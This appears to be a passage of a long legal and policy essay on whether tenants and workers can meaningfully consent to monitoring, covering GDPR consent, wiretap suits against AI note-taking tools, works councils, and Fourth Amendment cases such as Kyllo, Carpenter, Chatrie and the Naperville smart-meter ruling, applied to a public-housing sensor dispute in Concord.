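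Security and safety investigations also need old records. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) describes software that uses detailed logs to give a fuller picture of an insider attack. Such attacks can go unnoticed for months, so a firm has good reason to keep records of who opened which files, but much less reason to keep screenshots. After a gas leak, investigators need old readings from each part of the plant, but rarely a record of each worker's pulse.

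Some record-keeping rules are meant to protect workers. Federal rules require American employers to keep payroll records for three years, which helps staff who claim unpaid wages. Once somebody sues, both sides must also preserve the evidence. The Concord tenants want the court to order their data deleted, but if the authority had deleted everything after 30 days, their lawyers couldn't have counted 19 million motion events.

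Landlords and police should keep the log of who viewed their recordings for longer than the recordings themselves. A tenant in Brooklyn might not learn until a year later that an officer had been following her on camera. By then the footage should be gone, but she would still need to know who watched it, when and why.

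## When agreement to monitoring counts as consent

Landlords and employers often answer objections to monitoring by saying that the tenants or workers agreed to it. Equity Residential's lawyers point to a box that tenants ticked, and Concord's housing authority pointed to a lease addendum. Consent can turn a trespasser into a dinner guest, an effect that the philosopher Heidi Hurd calls "moral magic", as Solove recounts in *Murky Consent* (2024). But a signature is only evidence of consent, and sometimes weak evidence.

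### Five conditions

Consent is usually valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, can refuse without suffering for it, agrees to something specific, can change her mind later, and is entitled to agree on behalf of everyone the monitoring affects. The first four conditions are close to those in the European Union's GDPR, which requires consent to be informed, freely given, specific and unambiguous. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, according to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

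The table tests an addendum like Concord's and an ordinary American employee handbook in which the employer reserves the right to monitor any use of its systems.

| Condition | Lease addendum | Employee handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Partly: it covers smoke and noise but not motion | Barely: it names no tools |
| Free to refuse | No: refusing can cost the home | No: refusing can cost the job |
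| Specific | Partly: one device, but no alert limits | No: any tool, including future ones |
| Able to withdraw | No: it lasts as long as the tenancy | Only by resigning |
| Entitled to agree for others | Only for herself and, mostly, her children | Only for herself |

Better-written agreements could fix some of these failures. A landlord could list every sensor, and an employer could state that a webcam will take a photograph every three minutes, name the people who will see the photographs and promise to delete them after a week. But however the agreement is worded, a tenant may have no other flat to move to, and she can't consent on her carer's behalf.

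Some American judges have refused to treat vague monitoring policies as consent. An employee of the Loving Care Agency in New Jersey emailed her lawyer from a company laptop. The state's supreme court found the agency's monitoring policy ambiguous and held that she could still expect privacy in those emails, as Adem, Mitchell and Pontious explain in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*. But courts give messages to lawyers special protection, so the ruling may not protect a worker as well if her employer reads her messages to a friend.

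### Why European regulators distrust workers' consent

A worker who depends on her employer for income can hardly refuse a request to switch on cameras without fearing for her job. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) call this an imbalance of power and conclude that the legal basis for most processing of workers' data "cannot and should not be" consent. The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, took the same view in its *WP29 opinion on data processing at work*, writing that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent".

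The board allows exceptions where staff can refuse without any disadvantage. Its example is a film crew shooting in an office, where staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. The IAPP's *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* also lists optional perks, such as corporate discount schemes, and photographs on the company's website as examples.

European employers can monitor staff without consent, because it is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. An employer can rely on another, such as a legitimate interest in security, but then has to explain why it needs the monitoring and why the workers' interests don't outweigh its own. Even with valid consent, an employer can't collect more data than the purpose requires.

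An employer that asks staff for consent it doesn't need takes a risk. Greece's privacy regulator holds that an organisation that chose consent can't switch to another legal basis once somebody withdraws, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes legal commentary. Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* reports that the same regulator fined the accounting firm over its handling of staff data. Asking for unnecessary consent also misleads staff, who will reasonably assume they can refuse.

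Much of this would apply to landlords. The board thinks public authorities can rarely rely on consent either, and it presumes that people have not agreed freely when an organisation includes consent in non-negotiable terms. Concord's addendum would probably fail both tests if the city were in Europe. A private landlord isn't a public authority, but the board also treats substantial extra costs as pressure to consent, and moving house usually involves such costs.

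The presumption that workers cannot freely consent to monitoring is crude, because an engineer with three job offers can refuse a tracker far more easily than a warehouse packer can. But a regulator who wanted to measure each worker's bargaining power would have to ask workers about their savings and other job offers, so a general presumption with exceptions is probably more workable and less intrusive.

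### Staying in the job as agreement

American courts tend to ask whether the employer gave notice and the worker kept working. Most American workers have at-will jobs, which either side may end at any time for almost any reason. Brenda Jennings already worked for Minco Technology Labs when it announced random drug tests. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Jennings v. Minco Technology Labs, Inc*, a Texas appeals court held in 1989 that at-will employees who stay after hearing of such a change have accepted it.

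The Ohio Supreme Court went further in 2020, ruling by four votes to three that four employees of Sterilite, a private company, had consented to being watched while they urinated for a required drug test. It held that they consented by going ahead without objecting, according to Court News Ohio's *Workers Cannot Claim Invasion of Privacy after Direct-Observation Urine Tests* (2020). The employees had signed a consent form before they learned that the contractor running the tests had begun sending a monitor of the same sex to watch. Two then gave samples. The other two say they tried but couldn't produce one within the limit of two and a half hours, and Sterilite dismissed them.

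The majority of the judges reasoned that a worker has no right to keep her job, so "take the test or leave" is an offer she can turn down. The dissenters started from her right not to have an employer invade her privacy, which makes the same words a threat. An awkward consequence of the majority's view is that fear of dismissal can almost never make an at-will worker's agreement involuntary, however degrading the condition, because her employer may dismiss her for almost any reason.

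According to Tech Times, Glennis Von Sander-Timinski's employer dismissed her over AI webcam photographs after she had worked there for more than a decade, counting her time with the firm it took over. By the Ohio majority's reasoning, she was free to refuse the photographs because she could resign or commute six hours a day.

Tenants have more protection during a lease, since a landlord generally can't change its terms alone. New York tenants made that argument against compulsory face recognition in 2019 and succeeded, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Can my landlord require me to use facial recognition*. But the protection weakens at renewal, when the landlord can include a monitoring addendum in the new lease.

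### Why consent may not bear the weight

Solove thinks most consent to data collection is a fiction, and his reasons apply well to rented homes and workplaces, where the terms are take-it-or-leave-it. A tenant can't cross out the clause on sensors, and she needs the flat far more than a landlord with a waiting list needs her signature.

Most people also don't read what they accept. In a study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler that Solove cites, making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1 per cent. Equity's ticked boxes are therefore weak evidence that tenants knew what the locks recorded. In a Pew survey, 52 per cent of people wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects about them confidential. Shorter notices don't seem to solve the problem, because they have to leave out details that matter, and Omri Ben-Shahar and his team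 found that simplifying notices had essentially no effect on what people understood.

Even someone who reads the agreement carefully couldn't foresee every inference, such as using sound levels to work out when they wake up. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, writes that he doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell.

There are also too many systems to assess. By one estimate, reading every privacy notice the average person encounters in a year would take 76 days. Of the workplace monitoring programs that Northeastern researchers tested, the one that contacted the most outside domains contacted 54. If each domain had its own privacy policy and each took ten minutes to read, a worker would need nine hours to find out what the recipients might do with her data.

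Solove would keep consent but let it give only weak and limited permission. Anyone relying on it would have four duties: to obtain it properly, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Under such a rule, a signed addendum could allow a landlord to detect smoke but not to run a motion sensor that nobody had mentioned. The proposal would be hard for judges and regulators to apply, because they would have to decide what loyalty means between a landlord and a tenant whose interests partly conflict.

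### What defenders of contract reply

People routinely agree to terms they haven't read, and commerce seems to work anyway. The legal scholar Brian Bix, whom Solove quotes, concedes that real consent is missing from the vast majority of modern contracts. He argues that if people could easily escape contracts for lack of consent, nobody could predict which ones courts would enforce. Solove answers that this may be a good reason to enforce a contract, but it isn't a reason to call it consensual. The distinction matters in a lease because a landlord needs to know that a court will enforce the rent clause, but could run the building well without the same certainty about a clause on sensors.

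Richard Epstein, a well-known American defender of free contracting, says he is "proudly" among the consumers who never read the terms. He calls this "rational ignorance" because reading them would take more time than it is worth. In his 1984 article *In Defense of the Contract at Will*, he argued that workers' freedom to leave restrains employers, because those who abuse their power lose good staff and damage their reputation. On this view, people don't need to study every clause, because competition will supply unmonitored flats and jobs if enough people want them.

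Competition can only protect tenants and workers from bad monitoring terms if some of them notice the terms and go elsewhere. Solove cites research in which only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement. More people surely read a lease, but many of the tenants in Concord and San Francisco got their devices after moving in, when they could no longer compare flats. Workers also have little choice, because the OECD found that most American firms use some monitoring tool, though often a mild one. Competition would work better if landlords had to list monitoring devices next to the rent in their advertisements. If flats without sensors then let no faster than flats with them, that would be some evidence that renters don't mind sensors much.

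Some people would gain from accepting monitoring. A man with a bad reference for smoking indoors might offer to have a smoke sensor to get a flat he would otherwise be refused. A ban would protect his privacy, but he would lose the flat. Another tenant might accept a lock that logs her entries in exchange for $25 a month off the rent, or want a camera in the lobby because a former partner is violent. Forbidding these arrangements would be paternalistic. Solove agrees that people need some freedom to make such choices, even unwise ones.

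Accepting the lock for a rent discount is a free choice only if the tenant could rent the same flat without the lock at the normal rent. If the landlord first raises every rent by $25 a month and then offers the discount, a tenant who refuses the lock pays an extra $300 a year to keep the privacy she already had. There is no sign that Concord's tenants got any discount for accepting the monitor.

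Paternalism is a strong objection to a total ban on monitoring, but a much weaker one to a rule that lets landlords offer a deal that includes monitoring as long as tenants can refuse it. Even the milder rule would have a drawback, because a landlord who couldn't insist on a smoke sensor might reject an applicant with a bad reference.

### People who never signed

A tenant who freely agrees to a sensor consents only for herself. Two rulings on police searches address the related question of who may let outsiders into a shared or rented home.

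In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a landlord smelled whiskey mash at a house he had let and called the police. With his permission but without a warrant, officers climbed through an unlocked window while the tenant was out and found an illegal still. The U.S. Supreme Court held the search unconstitutional, even though the lease allowed the landlord to enter for various purposes of his own. By the same reasoning, a landlord who may come in to mend a boiler can't authorise the police to watch a live feed from the living room. The ruling concerned entry to a home, so it doesn't settle whether he may hand over readings he already has.

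In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife agreed to a police search of the couple's home, but her husband, who was also there, refused. Police searched anyway. The Court held, five to three, that her permission didn't override the objection of an occupant who was present. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that people who share a home accept the risk that others will let someone in. The majority admitted that it was drawing a fine line, because an occupant who is asleep in the next room and isn't asked gets no such protection.

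Neither ruling binds a private landlord, but *Randolph* is a useful guide when one housemate signs an addendum and the other refuses. Roberts's argument suits a visitor, because the housemate who invited him can watch him and ask him to leave. But a ceiling sensor keeps recording when the housemate who signed is out and the one who refused is home alone. The one who refused is also there for many hours every day, and the majority protected an occupant who was present and objected. A landlord can avoid the problem by asking every adult in the flat for consent and accepting any refusal.

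Children can't sign a lease, and their parents usually decide for them. For online services offered directly to a child, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation below 16, a limit that countries may lower to 13. Though it wasn't written for ceiling sensors, the rule suggests that a 16-year-old should have a say in whether a landlord can see when she comes home.

Home carers depend on the job that brings them to the flat, so their agreement to monitoring would be as weak as any other worker's. Asking dinner guests to sign a consent form would be absurd. For all these people, the practical protection is a device that collects little data about them, such as a smoke sensor rather than a lock with a code for each visitor.

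### Consent to recording speech

Under the US federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is generally enough to record a conversation, and most states have a similar rule. About a dozen, including California, require everyone's consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* calls these one-party and all-party rules. A manager in Texas may secretly record his own phone call with a worker, but in California he would need her consent if the call was confidential.

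In *Griggs-Ryan v. Smith* (1990), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that a tenant had implicitly consented to the recording of a phone call by taking it after clear warnings from his landlady. Beulah Smith ran a campground in Maine and let lodgers use her telephone. After repeated obscene calls in the summer of 1987, she began recording incoming calls on her answering machine and repeatedly told the tenant, Gerald Griggs-Ryan, that she was recording all of them. When a friend called him, she listened, suspected a drug deal and took the tape to the police. The friend had not consented, but the federal rule required consent from only one speaker.

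The judges relied on the fact that Griggs-Ryan had alternatives. He could have used another telephone, or rung his friend back, because Smith didn't record outgoing calls. A call-centre agent at her desk doesn't have those options. The court also accepted that consent can have limits, and distinguished an earlier case in which an employer had said it would monitor personal calls only long enough to find out that they were personal.

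Another appeals court rejected two shop owners' claim that an employee had implicitly consented to monitoring. One of the owners had warned the employee that he might be forced to monitor calls, but knowing that someone could listen doesn't amount to agreeing to it. A handbook that says only that the company "may" monitor calls is close to that warning, so it may not establish consent either.

A landlord who uses a microphone in a tenant's living room takes no part in the conversations there, so even under federal law he generally needs the consent of at least one speaker. The tenant's signature might cover her own conversations, but not those between two guests while she is out of the room. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived manual for prosecutors, mentions surveillance devices in apartment houses when it discusses implied consent. Implied consent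 makes sense for a lobby but not for a bedroom. These rules would not have stopped Concord's sensors, because a decibel reading contains no speech.

### AI note-takers

The same rules now apply to software that joins or listens to online meetings. Otter.ai's assistant transcribes meetings for an account holder. People without accounts who had attended these meetings sued the company, alleging that it recorded them without their consent. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose let their main claims under federal, California and Illinois law go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

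Otter argued that it was only the account holder's tool, like a tape recorder. The plaintiffs allege that it also keeps conversations to develop its own AI models. The judge found that keeping conversations for that purpose could make the company an outside eavesdropper under California's law, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

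Otter appears in the meeting as a visible participant, but its rival Granola captures sound from the user's own computer. According to a class action filed on 30 July 2026, Granola advertises that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." It offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert the others, but both are off by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). On some plans, Granola also trains its models on anonymised meeting data by default. The complaint alleges that users can opt out but participants without accounts cannot, as described in Bleicher and Landis's *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026).

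The Granola user consented, and federal law normally requires only one party's consent, so the plaintiffs rely on an exception for recordings made for a criminal or tortious purpose. In the Otter case, the plaintiffs say the wrongful purpose is taking people's conversations to train AI for profit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*. Barnes & Thornburg doubts that the exception will apply in the Granola case, because the federal appeals court for California requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself.

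An Illinois case went the other way from Otter's. On 13 January 2026, a federal judge dismissed a claim against RingCentral, a phone company with an AI call-analysis tool, and its customer Heartland Dental, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Inside Class Actions reports that the judge treated the analysis as part of the ordinary phone service and the use of calls to improve the AI as "at minimum incidental" to that service. The plaintiff had sued only under the federal act, so the decision doesn't settle what a state requiring all-party consent would allow.

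A notice that a call "will be recorded" may not cover everything done with the call. A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard this notice, but she alleges that nobody told her that SoundHound, an AI company, was answering, transcribing her words and keeping them to improve its models. Bleicher and Landis describe her suit as one of several based on gaps in notice. The same gap could arise at work, where an agent may know that her employer records calls to train new staff without having agreed to let a vendor train software on her voice.

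### An opt-out without a penalty

The most direct way to make agreement count as consent is to let people refuse without losing anything. New York City landlords must get written consent before collecting biometric data at the door and must provide another way in. In California, landlords generally can't require tenants to use only electronic keys that track when they come and go, so a tenant who prefers a metal key can keep the same flat at the same rent.

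Remote workers could similarly choose between webcam photographs and a weekly review of their finished work, provided that managers treated both groups alike in pay and promotion. Checking that would require comparing the groups' pay and promotions a year later, because a penalty for refusing the photographs may appear only in the next round of raises.

Refusing can still attract suspicion. If 290 of 300 households accept a smoke sensor, a caretaker may assume that the other ten smoke. A landlord could reduce the problem by keeping the list of refusals from caretakers and by making "no sensor" the default, so that households that don't want one don't have to refuse it.

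Opt-outs help only people who find them, and they can weaken a lawsuit. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a complaint that Google had switched on AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. One reason was that the plaintiffs couldn't seek an order against the features because they could turn them off themselves. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. A landlord might use the same argument against a tenant who never found the setting.

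### Fresh consent for each new use

Asking tenants for consent again whenever the purpose of monitoring changes would stop a landlord from relying on an old signature to start counting guests with a noise sensor. Solove cites a study of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the power to change their terms unilaterally. Under the GDPR, people must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another, so a tenant could allow smoke alerts without letting the company train its software on her air readings.

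If a building had six connected systems and each vendor asked for consent to four changes a year, a tenant would receive 24 requests and would soon accept them all without reading them. A landlord could group small changes, such as a new server, into an annual notice and ask separately only when a change would reveal something new about the tenant or send her data to someone new. Silence would have to count as a refusal, and the old settings would stay in place.

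Withdrawing consent can come too late if a vendor has already trained a model on the data. Granola says it can't guarantee that it didn't use the data before a user opted out, so vendors should get permission to train before the recording starts. They also need to ask the people they record, rather than leave that to customers. In *First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*, the law firm ZwillGen warns that a privacy policy can become a liability if a company uses it to shift that duty to customers.

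### Collective consent

Unions, works councils and tenant associations can make consent better informed and refusal easier. One expert can read the vendor's contract for 300 people, and nobody has to refuse alone. These groups can also ask for limits that an individual wouldn't get. One union, for example, won a ban on keyword searches of calls.

German works councils have the strongest powers. An employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if they can't agree. In 2017 a German company, K GmbH, agreed terms with its council for testing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. The company could load only the items listed in the agreement, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers, and couldn't use the system to evaluate staff during the test.

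The works council's chairman sued K GmbH, complaining that it had also transferred salaries, tax numbers and other private details. In 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded him €200. Without the list of permitted data, he would have found it harder to show which transfers went too far. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in the same case in December 2024 that a works agreement must itself comply with the GDPR, and that judges may review it fully. A works council can therefore agree to more protection for workers than the GDPR requires, but not to less.

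American unions have less bargaining power, and tenants have even less, because few landlords have to negotiate with a tenant association. San Francisco is a partial exception, since landlords of larger buildings there have had to meet with tenant associations and discuss their concerns in good faith since 2022, though they don't have to agree.

A tenant association could model an agreement on the Workday one. The agreement could list each sensor, the alert limits and the retention period, forbid eviction based on an alert alone, and expire after a year unless tenants renewed it. But a majority may want cameras that a minority hates, and guests and carers would have no vote. One reasonable approach would be to let tenants vote on what the landlord records in the shared lobby and let each household decide about sensors on its own ceiling.

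## When monitoring by a public landlord or employer is a search

A tenant of a public landlord who never freely agreed to a ceiling sensor can also argue that the sensor is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court has never ruled on sensors in public housing, so lawyers on both sides have to argue from cases about heat detectors, phones and electricity meters.

### The test for a search

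A judge first asks whether the government carried out a search, and then whether the search was reasonable. Officials carry out a search when they physically intrude on a person's body, home, papers or belongings to get information, as police do when they attach a tracker to a car. *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a phone booth, added a second test. Under that test, officials also carry out a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society regards the expectation of privacy as reasonable.

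A search can be legal. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, and a judge should grant one only if there is a fair probability that they will find it in the place they want to search. When officials have some other purpose, such as checking for faulty wiring, judges often weigh the intrusion against the public benefit.

### A heat detector outside a house

The Supreme Court case *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) began when a federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. In January 1992, the agent and a colleague pointed a thermal imager at the building from a car across the street. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building, which was consistent with the powerful lamps that indoor growers use. The scan helped the agents get a warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

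Five of the nine justices held that the scan was a search. The government had argued that the imager picked up only heat leaving the outside of the house and revealed nothing intimate. Justice Scalia answered that a powerful microphone also picks up only the sound leaving a house. In a home, he wrote, "all details are intimate details", and an officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the home. The majority also rejected the idea that learning what is happening inside by inference from a reading cannot be a search.

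That reasoning counts against the defence that Concord's sensors store only a decibel figure. A sound level is about as crude as a heat reading from a wall, and a landlord can draw inferences from it just as the agents did from the scan.

Scalia limited the rule to devices "not in general public use", so a landlord could argue that it doesn't cover noise monitors, which plenty of holiday-rental hosts already own. But a tenant with a sensor inside her flat can also rely on the physical test, and probably doesn't need to show that the sensor is rare. Scalia cited an earlier case in which the justices had objected to any physical invasion of a house, "by even a fraction of an inch". The agents never entered Kyllo's home, whereas Concord's staff fixed a device to the ceiling of each living room or hallway.

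### Phone records, from seven days to two hours

For a long time, the government could rely on the "third-party doctrine" when a company held the records. Under this doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give a business. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

The doctrine did not extend to the phone records of Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a string of shop robberies. Prosecutors used a court order that required less than probable cause to get his phone company's records of the masts his phone had connected to. The records covered 127 days and placed the phone near four of the robberies, according to Justia's summary of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

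In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), extracted by the UNC School of Government, the justices held, five to four, that obtaining a person's cellphone location records was a search. The majority reasoned that a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, that the records let police look back at anyone's past movements, and that people can hardly avoid creating them. It called its decision "a narrow one" and did not question "conventional surveillance techniques", such as security cameras. It held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether obtaining fewer would be.

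In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres around that time. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, the police cut the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

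On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police carried out a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data from Google. Five of the six justices in the majority agreed that people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location records, even if police take only two hours of them and get them from a company. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's property. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable and whether prosecutors may use the evidence.

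Two parts of Justice Kagan's majority opinion could help tenants. She wrote that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that a time limit gives little protection when police can pick their hours from a complete record. This answered the government's argument that two hours of data reveal little. She also responded to its argument that Chatrie had chosen to share his data, pointing out that Google pressed users to switch the service on without telling them in the prompt how often it would record them. Concord's housing authority likewise left the motion sensor out of its notices, and its tenants had less choice than someone setting up a phone.

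Justice Alito, dissenting, asked why police should need a warrant for phone locations but not for bank records, which can also show who has visited a psychiatrist or given money to a church. His objection is reasonable, and the majority did not give a general rule for which records require a warrant. Its holding covers phone location data, so it doesn't settle whether police need a warrant to get a private tenant's lock log from her landlord.

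The question is now less pressing for Google's users because the company moved Location History onto their devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

### Many harmless readings

One reading of 41 decibels reveals almost nothing, but a year of readings can show when somebody sleeps, works and has company. According to the "mosaic" argument, a judge should assess all the data together instead of piece by piece. The idea became prominent through *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by GPS for 28 days. Anyone could have seen the car on the road, but five justices thought that long-term tracking intruded on privacy because nobody expects the police to log every journey for weeks. In the Concord complaint, the ACLU and its co-counsel write that the data "paints a continuous mosaic of people's lives".

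The law professor Orin Kerr objected to this mosaic approach in a 2012 article. Judges had traditionally examined each thing an officer did separately, so the officer could know at the time whether it was a search. Under the mosaic approach, monitoring that was not a search on Monday could become one by some later day, even if the officer did nothing different. Kerr asked how long surveillance must last to become a search, which kinds of surveillance count, and whether courts should add together records from different sources. A housing manager with a lock log would face the same problem. If she may read one evening's entries but not a year's, she has no way to work out whether she may read a month's.

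The Supreme Court raised a similar objection to the government's position in 2026. Kagan asked whether an officer could request location data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. if police could freely take six hours of it. She concluded that any amount is protected, so there is no need to count hours.

*Kyllo* does the same for the inside of a home. Concord's tenants therefore don't need the mosaic argument to show that a search took place, but the amount of data should still count when a judge decides whether the search was reasonable.

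The argument that long-term tracking can be a search matters more to tenants outside their front doors than inside. A single image of a woman crossing a shared lobby is almost certainly not a search. But New York police officers can go back through weeks of public housing footage to follow her, which is much closer to the tracking in *Jones*. Kerr's objection is strongest here, because a judge who ruled for her would have to explain how many days of tracking are too many.

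### Electricity meters in Naperville

The case closest to Concord's involves a public electricity company. The city of Naperville, Illinois, used an $11 million federal grant to help replace its old meters, which staff typically read once a month, with smart meters that record electricity use every 15 minutes. The city kept the readings for up to three years. Residents who objected could have a meter without wireless transmission, but it recorded the same data.

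Smart-meter readings can reveal what happens in a home because appliances use power in recognisable patterns. A refrigerator, a television and a lamp for growing plants each draw it differently, so researchers can predict which appliances a home contains and when people use them. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a residents' group alleged that the data revealed when people slept, ate and went out. Three federal appeals judges on the Seventh Circuit assumed that these allegations were true because the case hadn't reached trial. EFF, a digital rights group, described their unanimous ruling as the first on the Fourth Amendment and smart-meter data.

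The judges held that collecting the readings was a search because the readings revealed at least as much as the heat scan in Kyllo. They rejected the city's argument that residents had shared the data by buying electricity, writing that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all." On their view, the collection itself was the search, so Concord's housing authority could not defend itself by showing that its staff never looked at the motion data.

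But the judges found the search reasonable. The utility wanted the data to restore power faster, charge less when demand was low and save on home visits. Its own staff handled the readings and had no interest in prosecuting anyone, and the city had promised not to give them to police without a warrant or court order. The judges said their conclusion could change if a city took readings more often, or if police or officials outside the utility had easier access to them.

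| | Naperville's meters | Concord's monitors |
|---|---|---|
| What they record | Electricity use every 15 minutes | Sound about once a minute, and the second when motion starts |
| Readings a day from one home | 96 | About 1,440 for sound alone |
| Main purpose | Running the electricity supply | Enforcing the lease |
| Who sees the readings | Staff of the utility | Staff of the landlord, who can start an eviction |
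| Likely consequence for the household | A different bill | A warning, a fine or an eviction case |

Concord's programme is harder to defend on every row. The authority could fairly reply that eviction is a civil matter, while the Seventh Circuit was concerned about criminal prosecution. But the judges relied on the utility not trying to catch anybody, and a tenant would probably rather pay a small criminal fine than lose a subsidised home. The authority also has a legitimate interest in enforcing the smoking ban. A judge could reasonably accept the smoke alerts and reject the motion log, which served no purpose the authority has named.

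AI could change the balance even if the meters stay the same. The judges noted that the accuracy of predictions about a home depends partly on the tools used to analyse the data. If Naperville ran its stored readings through a better model to look for illegal lodgers, it would learn more about each home and would be using the data for enforcement. A public landlord could do the same with old thermostat readings. A finding that a search was reasonable should therefore no longer apply once officials start using the data in a new way.

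The ruling that smart-meter readings are a search may not last. Kerr (2018) noted in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that it holds at least until the meters come into general public use. If nearly every home has one, a city could argue that Kyllo's exception for common technology applies.

### Inspectors, caseworkers and lease conditions

Public officials entered people's homes without suspecting a crime long before they had sensors. Roland Camara lived on the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building, where the permit didn't allow residential use. He repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to refuse. It also made such warrants easier to get by letting inspectors rely on the age of the buildings in an area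 or the time since the last inspection, without suspecting a problem in a particular apartment.

Concord's tenants say the authority never applied for a warrant, and that it couldn't get one because the monitoring has no end date and isn't aimed at any particular breach.

Four years after *Camara*, the Court reached the opposite result in *Wyman v. James* (1971). Barbara James, a mother in the Bronx who received welfare for her young son, refused a caseworker's home visit but offered to answer questions elsewhere. New York moved to end her payments. The majority held that the visit wasn't a search, and that it would have been reasonable even if it were. It reasoned that caseworkers gave written notice days ahead and didn't force their way in, that the visit was meant to protect the child, and that refusing it wasn't a crime. Justice Douglas, dissenting, asked whether the government could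 use its generosity to "buy up" people's rights.

A public landlord would surely cite *Wyman*, because subsidised rent is also a benefit, but the case is a better precedent for a scheduled yearly safety inspection than for a sensor that stays for the whole tenancy. James could have tidied up before the visit, watched what the caseworker looked at and shown her out, but a tenant has none of those chances with a sensor.

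Tenants can answer the benefit argument with the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it was free not to offer. The ACLU and its co-counsel cite a 2012 case in which a federal judge in Indiana rejected a housing authority's claim that tenants had consented to warrantless criminal searches by signing waivers in their leases. They also cite a 2024 New York decision that a public housing ban on lawful guns was probably an unconstitutional condition. Most of the housing cases they cite come from federal trial courts, whose decisions don't bind a New Hampshire judge.

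The doctrine can't invalidate every condition. A public landlord may forbid smoking, and the Court has sometimes let officials tie a benefit to a limited loss of privacy, as in *Wyman*. A sensible test would depend on how much privacy the tenant gives up and whether the housing programme needs her to. A smoking ban takes away little of her privacy, while letting the landlord log her movements for as long as she lives there takes away a great deal and does nothing to prevent smoking.

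New Hampshire's courts also recognize an exception for administrative searches, which are meant to enforce regulations rather than investigate a particular crime. Officials must show a substantial public interest, a need to proceed without a warrant, and rules that adequately substitute for a warrant. The state's cases mostly concern closely regulated businesses. Even if a judge extended the exception to homes, Concord's authority would have trouble meeting the last requirement, because it had no written policy on who could see the readings or how long to keep them.

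### Public employees

Public employees have some protection against searches by their employer, but less than tenants have at home. While Dr Magno Ortega, a psychiatrist at a California state hospital, was on leave during a misconduct inquiry, hospital officials searched his office and took personal items from his desk and filing cabinets. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), a majority of the justices found that he could expect privacy in his desk and cabinets, but the Court did not require a warrant. Justice O'Connor's leading opinion, for four justices, said a work-related search must have a good reason at the start and go no further than that reason justifies. An employee's expectation of privacy also depends on how the workplace operates, so a desk in an open office may get no protection.

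*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) applied this approach to text messages. The police department in Ontario, California, gave Sergeant Jeff Quon a pager with a monthly character limit, which he kept exceeding. A lieutenant told him that nobody would read his messages if he paid the extra charges. The chief later ordered two months of transcripts to find out whether the limit was too low for the job. In one of those months, at most 57 of the 456 messages Quon sent or received during working hours were about work, and some of the rest were sexually explicit.

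The justices unanimously ruled against Quon. They assumed he could expect privacy but found the search reasonable, because the department had a real work reason, reviewed only two months of messages and removed those from his off-duty hours. They didn't want to set a broader rule while workplace technology was still changing.

A public employer could cite *Quon* to defend an occasional audit of work accounts. The case is weaker support for software that reads every message, because such monitoring is not limited to a particular question or period.

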